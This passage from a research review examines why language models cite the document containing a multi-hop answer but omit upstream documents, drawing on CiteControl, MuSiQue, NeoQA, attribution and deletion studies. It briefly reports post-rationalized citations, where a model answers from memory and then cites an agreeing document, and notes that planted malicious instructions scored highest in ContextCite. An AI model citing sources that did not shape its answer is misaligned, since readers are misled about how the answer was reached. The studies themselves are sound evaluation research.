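Hu and colleagues attribute the missed gaps to shared keywords, because evaluators tend to accept a citation that contains the same names as the answer. Evaluators' prior knowledge would produce the same mistakes, especially with well-known facts from Freebase, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Because the deletions were random, some incomplete citations lack the fact that contains the answer. That gap is probably easier to notice than a missing upstream fact, so the results may understate how often evaluators overlook missing upstream documents.

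Buchmann and Gurevych cite these results as a reason to avoid automatic evaluators, whose accuracy they say can fall to about 50% in complex cases. That is a little harsh, because CAQA requires a choice among four labels, while entailment-based recall is a yes-or-no decision. TRUE, the model used in ALCE, agreed with human judges on 85% of recall decisions in Gao and colleagues' own check. But the same model scored 0.54 on the yes-or-no decision when Hu and colleagues tested it on their 215 hand-labelled answers. Different samples and prompts may explain part of that difference.

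TRUE was less reliable on precision, where it agreed with the judges 78% of the time. The judges accepted about a third of the citations that it marked irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute this to TRUE's inability to recognise partial support, which is what each document in a chain gives.

Researchers cannot always avoid these models. For two datasets with free-form answers and incomplete evidence lists, Buchmann and Gurevych use entailment models themselves.

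### Supporting the sentence or supporting the answer

On one view, the citations for the sentence about Kinshasa need to support only the sentence as written. ALCE scores citations this way, because its entailment prompt includes the documents and the statement but not the question. Tang and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o also omits the question.

There are good reasons to check a citation only against the sentence it follows. Readers normally take it to support that sentence, and the evaluator does not have to guess what else the writer meant. The same test also works for summaries, which don't answer a question. And a model that writes "The coup in Kinshasa was on 28 March 2004 [4]" has at least named the bridge entity, so a careful reader can see what still needs to be checked.

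A model can then improve its score by writing less. If it replaces "the capital of the DR Congo" with "Kinshasa", it needs one supporting document instead of two. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* similarly argues that scoring whole sentences tends to reward unnaturally short ones with a single claim. The problem is worst when the model is instructed to answer in one phrase, as in CiteControl, because most of the claim is then in the question.

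The other view is that the citations must support the sentence as an answer to the question. Rashkin and colleagues' standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), comes close to this view because it tests the expanded version of a reply. Under AIS, the bare date counts as the full claim about the capital, so document [2] is necessary.

Rashkin and colleagues first showed annotators the reply and the conversation without the source, and asked whether they could understand the reply. Annotators saw the source only after answering. The researchers found this order crucial for keeping judgements of clarity strict, since annotators who could already see the source might use it to fill in missing context.

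On a strict reading, however, [4] alone is enough under AIS for the Kinshasa sentence. The expanded version of a reply must have the same truth conditions as the reply has in context. "The coup in Kinshasa was on 28 March 2004" is already a complete claim, and its truth doesn't depend on Kinshasa being the capital. Hu and colleagues also require the evidence to support the fact that the reply is the answer to the question, so [2] is necessary for all three wordings.

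One objection to the stronger standard is that it has no obvious stopping point, because every question takes some knowledge for granted. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a short biography of George Harrison that mentions "his debut solo album". To use it as evidence, an annotator has to assume that "his" refers to Harrison. Nobody would ask for a separate citation for that, but it is hard to say where common knowledge ends. Annotated evidence sets fix a stopping point by listing the documents that count, which is somewhat arbitrary but the same for every model.

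For questions like the one about the coup, the stronger standard is better because the weaker one would also accept a well-supported sentence about a coup in the wrong city. An entailment-based score can test for the stronger standard only if the researcher first rewrites the reply as a full answer to the question and the evaluator does not fill in the missing link itself. Filtered recall on an annotated chain needs neither the rewriting nor the evaluator.

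## Why is the answer document cited and the upstream document missed?

Models may cite the answer document only because it contains the answer. A model that has just written "28 March 2004" can find the same string in document [4]. Document [2], which only identifies Kinshasa as the capital, contains nothing that resembles the date.

Buchmann and Gurevych measured how common this kind of match is. For each document in CiteControl, they calculated what share of the correct answer's words and what share of the question's words appear in it. The table gives the averages in percent. BoolQ-M is their set of yes/no questions, each of which needs only one paragraph.

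| Dataset | Document | Answer's words | Question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | hop -3 | 7 | 36 |
| MuSiQue | hop -2 | 8 | 40 |
| MuSiQue | hop -1 | 12 | 46 |
| MuSiQue | hop 0 | 97 | 44 |
| MuSiQue | distractors | 10 | 43 |
| NeoQA, chains | hop -1 | 48 | 71 |
| NeoQA, chains | hop 0 | 96 | 65 |
| NeoQA, chains | distractors | 43 | 50 |
| NeoQA, time spans | evidence | 17 | 67 |
| NeoQA, time spans | distractors | 14 | 54 |
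| BoolQ-M | evidence | 3 | 72 |
| BoolQ-M | distractors | 2 | 27 |

On MuSiQue, the answer document contains 97% of the answer's words, while upstream documents contain 7% to 12%, about the same as distractors. Matching documents to the answer alone would easily identify the answer document (hop 0) but would not distinguish upstream documents from distractors.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on CiteControl, and citation recall followed the same pattern, dropping sharply from hop 0 to the earlier hops. This is only a correlation, because the answer document differs from the others in more than its wording. The experiment by Wallat and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause, because Command-R+ cited some unsupportive documents once they contained a phrase from the answer. A verbatim match can therefore attract a citation, but this doesn't establish whether it also draws citations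 away from other documents.

### Yes/no questions and time spans

Most models can cite a document that doesn't contain the answer's words. On BoolQ-M, where the answers are yes or no, 15 of the 18 models had a filtered recall above 97%, and the other three were the smallest.

BoolQ-M is an easy test, though. Its distractors are random paragraphs from other questions, so the evidence paragraph is usually the only one on the right subject. It contains 72% of the question's words, compared with 27% for the distractors. In MuSiQue, upstream documents share about as many words with the question as the distractors do. The BoolQ-M result therefore shows that models can cite a document that doesn't contain the answer when the question makes that document easy to identify, but not that they could pick it out from similar ones.

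NeoQA allows a closer comparison, because its chains and its time-span questions both require two articles, mixed with others from the same storyline. In a chain, one of the two articles contains the answer verbatim, while in a time-span question neither does. Most models cited better on time-span questions than on chains, and their recall for the upstream article in a chain was lower than their average recall on time-span questions. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that the verbatim match biases the model towards citing only the answer document.

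This is the best evidence that the answer document crowds out the rest, but the two kinds of question differ in other ways too. A time-span question describes both events, so each article matches a different part of the question. For instance, the example in the NeoQA prompt asks how long passed between one company sharing the findings of a review and another discovering a fault in its cameras. A chain question, however, doesn't name the bridge entity. A model also needs both dates to work out a time span, whereas it might pick the right option on a chain question without using the upstream article. Filtered recall counts only correct answers, so for time-span questions it mostly covers cases in which the model found both articles. The example in the prompt also has two citations, which may help models with time-span questions in particular.

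For NeoQA, Buchmann and Gurevych had to infer the order of the two articles, and they labelled the one with more of the answer's words as hop 0. High recall at hop 0 therefore means that models prefer the article that shares more words with the answer, but it isn't separate evidence about the order of the reasoning steps.

A researcher could test crowding out directly by rewording the answer in the answer document and changing nothing else. If models then cited the upstream document more often, the verbatim match would be a cause of the omission. CiteControl does not include pairs of examples that differ only in this way.

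### Searching from the question and from the answer

The question should lead to the first document in the chain, since it normally names something that document describes. Buchmann and Gurevych tested two search methods, using the question and the correct answer together as the query. One, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. The other, Dragon, is a neural network that converts the query and each document into vectors and compares them.

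Both methods were weaker than the language models on the answer document and relatively better on earlier ones. On MuSiQue, their recall was higher at hop -3 than at hop -2, which was not true of the language models. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute this to the words that early documents share with the question.

Their overlap figures support that explanation on NeoQA, where the upstream article contains 71% of the question's words and distractors contain 50%. They contradict it on MuSiQue, where documents at hop -3 share fewer words with the question (36%) than documents at hop -2 (40%) or distractors (43%) do.

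The explanation could still be right in a modified form. The overlap measure counts "what" and "is" as much as a name like "Billy Giles", while BM25 would give the name far more weight. Four-step questions also tend to be longer, which lowers the share of their words that any one paragraph can contain. But the scoring may account for some of the rise at hop -3. The search methods rank all 20 documents, and the score counts the top five for a four-step question but only the top four for a three-step one. Documents at hop -3 occur only in four-step questions, so they always get the top-five cutoff. A randomly ranked document has a 25% chance of being in the top five and a 20% chance of being in the top four.

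The language models read the question too, so access to it cannot explain why they differ from the search methods.

A search that uses only the question has trouble finding the last document in the chain. *SHREK* (Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a question about which symphony collaborated with the band that composed "Seek and Destroy". The passage on the song names Metallica, and the passage on Metallica names the San Francisco Symphony. The second passage contains the answer but shares almost no words with the question.

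This is normal on MuSiQue. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) examined 303 of its two-step questions and found none that named the subject of the second document. Comparison questions usually name both subjects. When a classifier predicted that it would help, Bacellar also added to the search the sentence that introduces the next entity. On MuSiQue, this raised the share of second documents that appeared in the top five results from 64% to 70%.

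Bacellar (2026), in *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*, calls the final document the hardest to retrieve. A vector search using the question placed it in the top ten for 69% of MuSiQue questions. In *StratRAG* (2026), the top two search results included 67% of the needed documents for bridge questions and 88% for comparison questions, though there were only 17 of the latter. For bridge questions, one needed document was nearly always at or near the top, so the search usually left the other out of the top two.

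In *BridgeRAG* (2026), the second document's relevance depends on the first. In its example, a passage about Maria Shriver becomes relevant only after the search has reached Arnold Schwarzenegger. A scoring model given only the question scores a passage about the film *The Terminator* higher.

Searching from the question and citing from the answer thus seem to miss documents for the same reason. The bridge entity connects the documents but appears in neither the question nor the answer, so matching against only one of them mostly finds the document at that end of the chain. This would explain why the answer document is hard to retrieve but easy to cite. If so, a search using both the question and the answer should do worst in the middle of a long chain, which fits the dip at hop -2. This explains language models less completely, because they also have the question, yet their recall does not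 rise again at the first document.

### Stopping after the answer document

Unlike language models, search methods also cannot stop early. They rank every document, and the score counts a fixed number of them, whereas a language model determines how many documents it cites.

On MuSiQue, models mostly cite too few documents. In the 504 correct answers where GPT-5.2's citations were incomplete, it cited on average one document fewer than needed, and 89% of its citations were right. GPT-OSS-120B was short by 1.3 documents, and 92% of its citations were right. When these models miss an upstream document, they usually leave it out rather than cite a distractor in its place. Results on NeoQA are more mixed. Qwen3-8B was short by only 0.1 articles on average in its incomplete cases, but just 58% of its citations were right, so there it more often cited the wrong article.

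The short answer format encourages models to cite only the document that contains the answer. The MuSiQue prompt allows only a single phrase, so the only claim in the Kinshasa answer is a date, which document [4] supports. If the answer also had to say that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, the model would have an obvious place to cite document [2].

This seems plausible, but CiteControl does not compare answers to the same questions with and without an explanation, so it cannot show how much the short format matters. Some of its results suggest that a short answer is not enough to cause the omission. Models cite the evidence for "Yes" well, and most cite the two articles behind "28 days" better than those in a chain. Ten of the 18 models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The intermediate claim would normally appear there, but these models still leave upstream documents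 out of the final citations. Brevity alone therefore does not seem to explain the omission. A short answer probably contributes most to it when one document covers everything the model has written.

A model may also answer without ever explicitly forming the intermediate claim. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models can answer two-step questions correctly without explicitly identifying the bridge entity, although the first document still contributes to the answer. Even if the prompt allowed a longer answer, such a model might have no clear statement about the bridge entity to attach a citation to.

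### Documents that the model overlooks

A model might also omit a document because it never picked that document out from the distractors. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested how the position of the evidence affects answers. They gave models 18 documents, two of which were needed to answer the question, and placed those two in the first, middle or final third of the prompt.

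On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly with both documents in the first third and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one document in each position, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of the two results. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because the document in the worse position largely determines the result.

They then told the models which two documents contained the answer. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the evidence was in the final third. They conclude that models often fail to recognise the evidence, rather than failing to combine it. They note that the hint also reduces the search from 18 documents to two, so the gain is an upper limit on the effect of recognition alone.

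The distance between the two documents made little difference as long as both stayed in the same third. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) found in *Masking in Multi-hop QA* that accuracy falls as the needed documents move apart. But they kept the last document of the chain at the end of the prompt, so each added distractor also pushed the earlier documents towards the middle. Position may therefore explain at least part of their result.

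On NeoQA, position mattered less and hints that pointed to the wrong documents did little harm, while on MuSiQue such hints lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the questions. A model can look up two dates independently for a NeoQA question, but in a MuSiQue chain it needs the first link to find the second. They add that NeoQA's answer options might help by giving the model words to look for.

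These findings are causal because the researchers moved the documents and changed the hints, but they measured answers rather than citations. Filtered recall already excludes most questions that the model got wrong because it overlooked a document. On the remaining questions, overlooking the upstream document can explain why the model didn't cite it only if the model reached the answer without that document.

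When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it did at least as well with 16 distractors as with none, which suggests that it had little trouble finding the evidence. In CiteControl, the same model gave incomplete citations for 761 of about 1,200 correct MuSiQue answers, mostly by citing too few documents. The prompts differed, but overlooked documents are unlikely to explain so many omissions.

### Attention to the answer document

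While a language model writes, its attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. Huang and colleagues measured the average attention from the words of the answer to each document. When Qwen2.5-7B answered a MuSiQue question correctly, its attention was highest on the last document in the chain. That attention did not change when they removed the first document, so the link between the answer and the document containing it seems not to depend on the rest of the chain. However, high attention does not prove that a document influenced the answer, and the study did not look at citations.

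In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) tested which components cause a model to give its answer. They changed facts in short passages, for instance by moving the Space Needle from Seattle to New York, so that the model had to take its answer from the passage. They then replaced the outputs of individual components with the outputs those components produced on unrelated text. Replacing the outputs of about ten attention heads made the model's original answer very unlikely. The attention of a single head often identified the exact words that contained the answer, even when the model was answering from memory.

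This helps explain why the answer document is easy to identify. The model copies words from it, and at least one head points to them. An upstream document may contain no words to copy. Consistent with this, Buchmann and Gurevych found that citation methods based on attention from the answer also became less accurate on earlier links. But Basu and colleagues studied how models produce answers, and did not test whether the same heads determine which documents a model cites.

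### Tracing the decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the citation itself in Llama-3.1-8B. They used simple questions that need one fact, with one document in the prompt, and told the model to add "[1]" only if it used the document. Their method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and record its internal activations.
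2. Run it again with the same question and an irrelevant document of the same structure.
3. Copy one activation from the first run into the second and check whether the model becomes more likely to cite.

They also copied activations in the other direction to see which ones a citation depends on. To measure the effect, they compared the model's scores for two possible next tokens at the end of the answer, the opening bracket of a citation and a full stop. If $D$ is the bracket's score minus the full stop's, then

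$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the copied activation changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for a citation.

The decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same entity appeared in the document and the question. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later components passed this information to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the effect, but no single head could restore most of it.

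The activation at the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation, although later layers gather information there. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the decision to cite may run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. They did not trace the answer process, so it is unclear how much the two processes overlap.

The entity-matching finding is causal, but it does not explain why models miss the upstream document. If anything, it predicts that they would cite it. In the Kinshasa example, document [2] shares the name "DR Congo" with the question, yet it is the one a model tends to omit. The experiment could not reveal this conflict because its single document contained both the entity from the question and the answer.

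The result also carried over only partly to questions that need several documents. Amplifying the components by a factor of 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations on the simple questions. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the same change raised the share of responses that cited all the needed documents and no others from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components that make the model cite one document evidently do little to make it cite a complete set. The starting figure is so low that the set-up probably contributed to it, and van Dort and Heuss note that some responses named their source in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1".

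A patching experiment on a two-document chain would be more informative, because one document would contain the entity named in the question and the other would contain the answer. It could show whether the model cites a document because it matches the entity or because it matches the answer, and whether a strong match with the answer suppresses the citation of the other document.

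## Does an uncited document mean an unused one?

A model that answers the Kinshasa question with "28 March 2004 [4]" may or may not have used document [2]. It may have read in [2] that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, used that name to find the coup in [4], and cited only [4]. It may have learned the capital in training and not needed [2]. Or it may never have worked out which city the question meant, and taken the date from [4] because no other document reports a coup.

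The reader is missing the same document in every case, but only the model that read [2] used a document without citing it. The responses look identical, so researchers distinguish the cases by changing the documents and running the model again.

### Deleting or altering the upstream document

The simplest test is to delete [2]. A model that relies on it can no longer connect the DR Congo to Kinshasa, but a model that remembers the capital still gives the right date. A model that guesses also gives the right date if [4] is the only report of a coup. A researcher can detect guessing by adding an invented report of a coup on a different date in Lubumbashi, another city in the country.

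Altering [2] is more informative than deleting it. The table shows what one would expect with the Lubumbashi report in the prompt:

| Document [2] | Model that depends on [2] | Model that remembers the capital | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | Kinshasa date | Kinshasa date | either date |
| deleted | either date | Kinshasa date | either date |
| names Lubumbashi as the capital | Lubumbashi date | Kinshasa date | either date |

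A real model that has memorized the capital may still use [2] when it is there, and rely on memory only after [2] is deleted. Its answer stays the same, so we could wrongly conclude from the test that [2] played no part. Altering [2] can mislead us for a different reason, because a model that normally relies on [2] may reject the altered claim if it contradicts what the model has memorized.

Huang and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge matters here. They deleted the first document of the chain from MuSiQue questions. They also asked Qwen2.5-7B the first sub-question without any documents, to find out whether it already knew the link. The table gives its accuracy on two-step questions before and after the deletion, in percent:

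| Setup | Link unknown | Link known |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 26.0 → 20.8 | 33.6 → 33.3 |
| Reasons first | 40.3 → 14.8 | 40.2 → 30.0 |
| Trained on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.5 → 52.2 |

When the model reasoned first with all the documents present, it was equally accurate whether or not it knew the link. Deleting the first document lowered accuracy by 25.5 points when the model didn't know the link and by 10.2 when it did. The smaller loss could mean that the model used the document less often when it knew the link, or that it used the document just as often but could also recall the link from memory. Deleting the document can't distinguish between these explanations. The 10.2-point loss does show that the model doesn't always supply a link from memory, even when it knows it.

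The model lost much less when it had to answer directly. Even when it failed to state the link when asked, it kept 20.8 of its 26.0 points, so many of its correct answers probably came from guessing, though it might have learned some of those links anyway. Reasoning seems to make the model depend more on the upstream document, which is relevant to the reasoning models in CiteControl.

A changed answer after deleting a document isn't conclusive either. On three-step questions with a known first link, accuracy after reasoning rose from 30.8% to 39.7% when the document was deleted. Deleting text evidently does more than remove a fact, so a fair test also needs a control in which the researcher deletes something irrelevant. The REALHOP audit of MuSiQue included such a control and found that deleting irrelevant text had almost no effect.

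### Scoring influence with random deletions

Deleting one document at a time also fails when two documents state the same fact, since either can replace the other. *ContextCite* instead deletes random subsets of the context. It usually scores sentences, but the method works for whole documents too:

1. Record the model's original response.
2. Delete a random half or so of the sources and compute how likely the model is to give the same response. Repeat this at least 32 times.
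3. Fit a linear model that predicts this likelihood from which sources remain.

If $v_i$ is 1 when source $i$ remains and 0 when it is gone, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response, the linear model is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the influence score of source $i$. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sources.

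A made-up calculation shows what these scores would mean for a chain. Suppose that the probability of "28 March 2004" is 95% when the model has everything it needs and 5% otherwise. Averaging over all possible deletions, and ignoring the push towards zero, gives these scores:

| Situation | [2] | [4] | [7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs [2] and [4] | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| [7] also names the capital | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
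| The model remembers the capital | 0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| The model guesses from [4] | 0 | 5.9 | 0 |

Random deletion handles the duplicate well because it gives both [2] and [7] a positive score, even though deleting either one alone would have no effect. But a researcher cannot delete the model's memory in the same way, so a score of zero for [2] could mean that the model remembered the capital or that it guessed.

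*ContextCite* tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions per response, it matched or beat alternatives such as attention and text similarity at finding the sentences that made the response more likely. But the scores measure how much a sentence influenced the response, not whether it supports what the response says. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, the planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

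Running a model 32 extra times for every answer takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, a method that learns how well each attention head predicts the effect of a deletion. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each. Scoring a new answer then took less than half as long as running the model once, and the scores were about as accurate as those from many deletions.

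They also used AT2 to keep only the most influential passages for 4,000 HotpotQA questions. This improved the answers, so the passages it kept must often have included useful evidence. But given HotpotQA's shortcuts, that evidence may often have been just the answer document, and neither paper's main results separate upstream documents from answer documents.

Basu and colleagues use a few attention heads to attribute answers, and they report results by number of hops. Their F1 on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B was 0.59 for one hop, 0.51 for two and 0.43 for five, though the number of examples varied between hop counts, especially above two. They suggest using multi-hop questions instead of simple ones to choose the heads.

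When a model reasons before answering, deleting a document can also fail to show that the model used it. Suppose the model has written "the capital is Kinshasa" in its reasoning. If a researcher deletes [2] but leaves the reasoning in place, the date remains just as likely, and [2] scores close to zero even though the reasoning depended on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method can also score the reasoning as a source, which would show that the answer came from that sentence. To trace the sentence back to [2], a researcher would have to score [2]'s effect on it separately, or delete [2] and let the model reason again.

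### How much influence does the upstream document have?

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* directly compares how much the two documents affect the answer. The researchers deleted each word or word fragment in turn, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and added up the changes for each document. For Gemma-3-27B on two-step questions, the upstream document accounted for at least a third of the combined total.

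The upstream document's share was generally higher when the model answered the full question correctly but got the first sub-question wrong. In these cases, distractors similar in topic to the upstream document also hurt more than unrelated ones. If the model had been guessing from the answer document alone, the distractors' topic should have mattered less.

These figures don't apply to CiteControl, because the researchers first discarded every question that their models could answer without the full set of documents. This left 1,312 of 3,417 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, all of which required the upstream document. The result shows that models use upstream documents when they need them, and the large number of discarded questions suggests that they can often answer without them.

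The same study translated one document at a time into another language. Translating the upstream document lowered answer F1 by 0.8 points on average across models, and translating the answer document lowered it by 8.5. This gap may come from the scoring rather than from the upstream document mattering less. F1 counts matching words, so a model loses points if it copies the right answer in the wrong language, and it normally copies from the answer document.

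### What models can answer without documents

Buchmann and Gurevych also asked five models their questions with no documents at all. The MuSiQue figures are answer F1 and the NeoQA figures are accuracy, both in percent:

| Model | MuSiQue, without | MuSiQue, with | NeoQA, without | NeoQA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.9 | 61.8 | 10.4 | 84.8 |
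| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.9 | 70.2 | 38.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 34.9 | 71.8 | 47.0 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 | 75.8 | 46.7 | 96.1 |

Without any documents, GPT-5.2 still gets nearly half of its MuSiQue score. It also scores far above chance (about 17%) on NeoQA, even though it cannot have remembered the events. The wording of the questions and options must therefore contain clues to the answers, so guessing could explain some of the missing citations on NeoQA.

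Zhang and colleagues ran a similar no-document test in their study of document position and concluded that their models relied on the documents, not on memory. But this kind of test mostly measures whether a model knows the final answer. Many models that could not date the coup would still know that Kinshasa is the capital, so they would not need [2]. The test can therefore understate how often memory replaces a document earlier in the chain.

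On MuSiQue, models cited the evidence better for questions they could already answer without the documents. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected prior knowledge to make citations worse, since a model that can already answer the question has less need for the documents. They counted a question as known if the model's F1 without documents was above 0.7 and as unknown if it was below 0.3, left out the rest, and compared filtered recall in the two groups. On the two CiteControl datasets where one paragraph is enough to answer each question, prior knowledge helped some models and hurt others.

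One possible reason is that knowledge helps a model recognise the evidence. A model that knows the name Kinshasa can look for a document that connects it to the DR Congo, while a model that doesn't must first find the connection. The known questions may also be easier. If more of the known questions had two steps, their recall would be higher without any change in behaviour, because a model that cites only the answer document scores 1/2 on a two-step question and 1/4 on a four-step one. The comparison doesn't hold the number of steps constant, so it is weak evidence that knowledge itself improves citation. It does count against the idea that models omit upstream documents mainly because they already know the answer.

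### Citations that did not shape the answer

Models also sometimes cite documents that had no effect on their answers. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the claim and helped lead the model to make it. They suspect that models often answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization.

They tested for this indirectly by planting phrases from Command-R+'s earlier answers in documents that didn't support them. When the model had originally cited the document for another statement, it cited that document in 55% of the new answers that repeated the phrase. The rate was similar, 57%, for documents it had judged relevant but not cited.

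Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited under one condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. They also used mostly simple questions from NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real search queries, and did not examine omitted documents.

A follow-up check helps in judging deletion tests. When the researchers gave the model only the planted document, it produced the same phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, so a few of these documents may have influenced the original answer. But when they gave it only the documents it had originally cited, it failed to reproduce the phrase more than half the time. Some of those citations may have been unfaithful, but answers also vary when the context changes. In the main experiment, about 30% of the phrases disappeared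 when the researchers added a random document.

Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or name its memory as the source. By that standard, a model that knew the capital was right to omit [2]. Buchmann and Gurevych require the citation anyway, because the reader needs it to check the answer. Their rule is better when citations are for verification, but under it even a perfect set of citations would not show how the model reached its answer.

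### Testing cited and uncited documents together

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines a citation check with a deletion test. The system retrieves ten documents for a HotpotQA question, has Qwen2.5-3B answer with citations, and then deletes each document in turn, whether or not the model cited it. Each document's influence score gives 80% weight to the change in the answer's words and 20% to the change in the set of citations. The system labels a document "uncited influential" if the model did not cite it but its score is above a cutoff.

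This is close to the test needed to tell whether a model used documents it didn't cite, but there is very little data. Faizan and Alharthi evaluated answers and citations on 7,405 questions without the deletions, because those would have required about 11 model runs per question. The evidence on influence comes from one worked example, a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the two correct documents. In the deletion test, one of them was rated influential and the other weak, and seven uncited documents were also rated influential.

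This doesn't show that the model relied on those seven documents without citing them. Deleting almost any document changed the output, including the one marked as weak. The average score across the ten documents was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65. The cutoff is normally the median score, which marks about half the documents as influential, or more if there are ties. This is also a comparison question, so it has no upstream document.

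The method can also miss influence, as Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge. Deleting a document might lower the model's confidence in its answer from 90% to 60% without changing the answer. A measure based on probabilities, such as the one in *ContextCite*, would detect the drop.

### What an omission says about the model's reasoning

A missing citation leaves the reader with an incomplete list of evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model used the document. To find out, a researcher has to delete the document and ask the same question again. If deleting it reliably changes the answer and deleting irrelevant text does not, the model relied on the document without citing it. If the answer stays the same and the model cannot supply the missing link when asked, it probably guessed. If the answer stays the same and the model can supply the link, it may have read the document or ignored it.

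The rebuilt MuSiQue questions from the REALHOP audit would remove much of this last ambiguity, because a model that answered one correctly without citing an upstream document would very likely have used that document.

For ordinary MuSiQue questions, models seem to use some uncited documents but not others. Most deletions in the audit did not change the answer, so many uncited documents were probably unnecessary. But when Qwen2.5-7B reasoned first, it lost a quarter of its accuracy on known links and almost two thirds on unknown ones. Reasoning models therefore probably read and use some of the upstream documents they don't cite, particularly when the bridge entity is obscure.

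## What does citing more documents cost in precision?

A model that correctly cites the answer document and nothing else has a precision of 1, but its recall drops as the chain gets longer. A model that cites all 20 documents in a CiteControl prompt has the opposite problem. The table compares the two using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Links in the chain | Answer document only: precision / recall | F1 | All 20 documents: precision / recall | F1 |
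|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 / 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.10 / 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1 / 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 / 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1 / 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 / 1 | 0.33 |

Citing only the answer document scores higher in every row, though its lead shrinks on longer chains.

### When does another citation raise F1?

Suppose that a question needs $n$ documents, and that a model has cited $c$ documents, of which $h$ are right. Precision is then $h/c$ and recall is $h/n$, which gives

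$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{c+n}$$

If the model cites one more document, and $p$ is the chance that this document is needed, the expected F1 becomes

$$\frac{2(h+p)}{c+n+1}$$

This is higher than before if $(h+p)(c+n) > h(c+n+1)$, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{h}{c+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Another citation therefore raises expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. When only the answer document is cited, F1 is 2/3 on a two-link chain, so the threshold is one third. On a four-link chain, the threshold is one fifth. In the two-link Kinshasa example, citing document [2] would raise expected F1 if it had a 40% chance of being needed.

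The threshold rises as the model finds more of the chain. With three of four links cited and no errors, it is 3/7, or about 43%. It never exceeds one half, so leaving out a document that is more likely than not to be needed always lowers expected F1. Guessing at random also lowers expected F1, because even on a four-link chain, a random choice from the other 19 documents has at most a 16% chance of being right.

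Applying the rule requires the number of documents the question needs, which the model often won't have. The rule also applies only to set-based scoring, since entailment-based precision depends on the wording of the model's answer.

The search baselines in CiteControl show why recall alone can mislead. Buchmann and Gurevych let each search method return one more document than the evidence set contains, so at least one returned document is always wrong. Dragon, the neural search method, had a recall of 70% on MuSiQue. If its recall was the same on two-link questions, its precision there was 47% and its F1 was 0.56. Citing only the answer document would have a lower recall (50%) but a higher F1 (0.67).

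### Citation order and precision in CiteControl

For most models in CiteControl, precision falls from the first citation to the last. Buchmann and Gurevych conclude that models list their citations roughly in order of confidence. The GPT models are exceptions, with high precision at every position.

Confidence may not be the only reason for the decline. Late citations come disproportionately from lists that are too long, and such lists always contain an error. If a question needs two documents and the first two citations are right, the third must be wrong. Some models may also have copied the sample answers in the prompts, which list document numbers in ascending order. The order of their citations would then not show differences in their confidence.

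Models that come closer to the right number of citations also tend to be less precise. The table shows some of the MuSiQue results. The recall column shows filtered recall, and the other two columns cover only correct answers with incomplete citations.

| Model | Recall (%) | Average shortfall in citations | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.9 | 1.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.3 | 1.4 | 92.7 |
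| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.1 | 1.0 | 85.4 |
| Phi-4 | 75.4 | 0.5 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 80.5 | 1.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 88.8 |

Part of this relationship comes from looking only at incomplete answers. Suppose a model leaves out one of two needed documents. If it cited one document, its precision can be 100%, but if it cited two, at least one was not needed, so its precision is at most 50%. Longer citation lists will therefore look less precise among these answers, even if the model is no worse at choosing documents.

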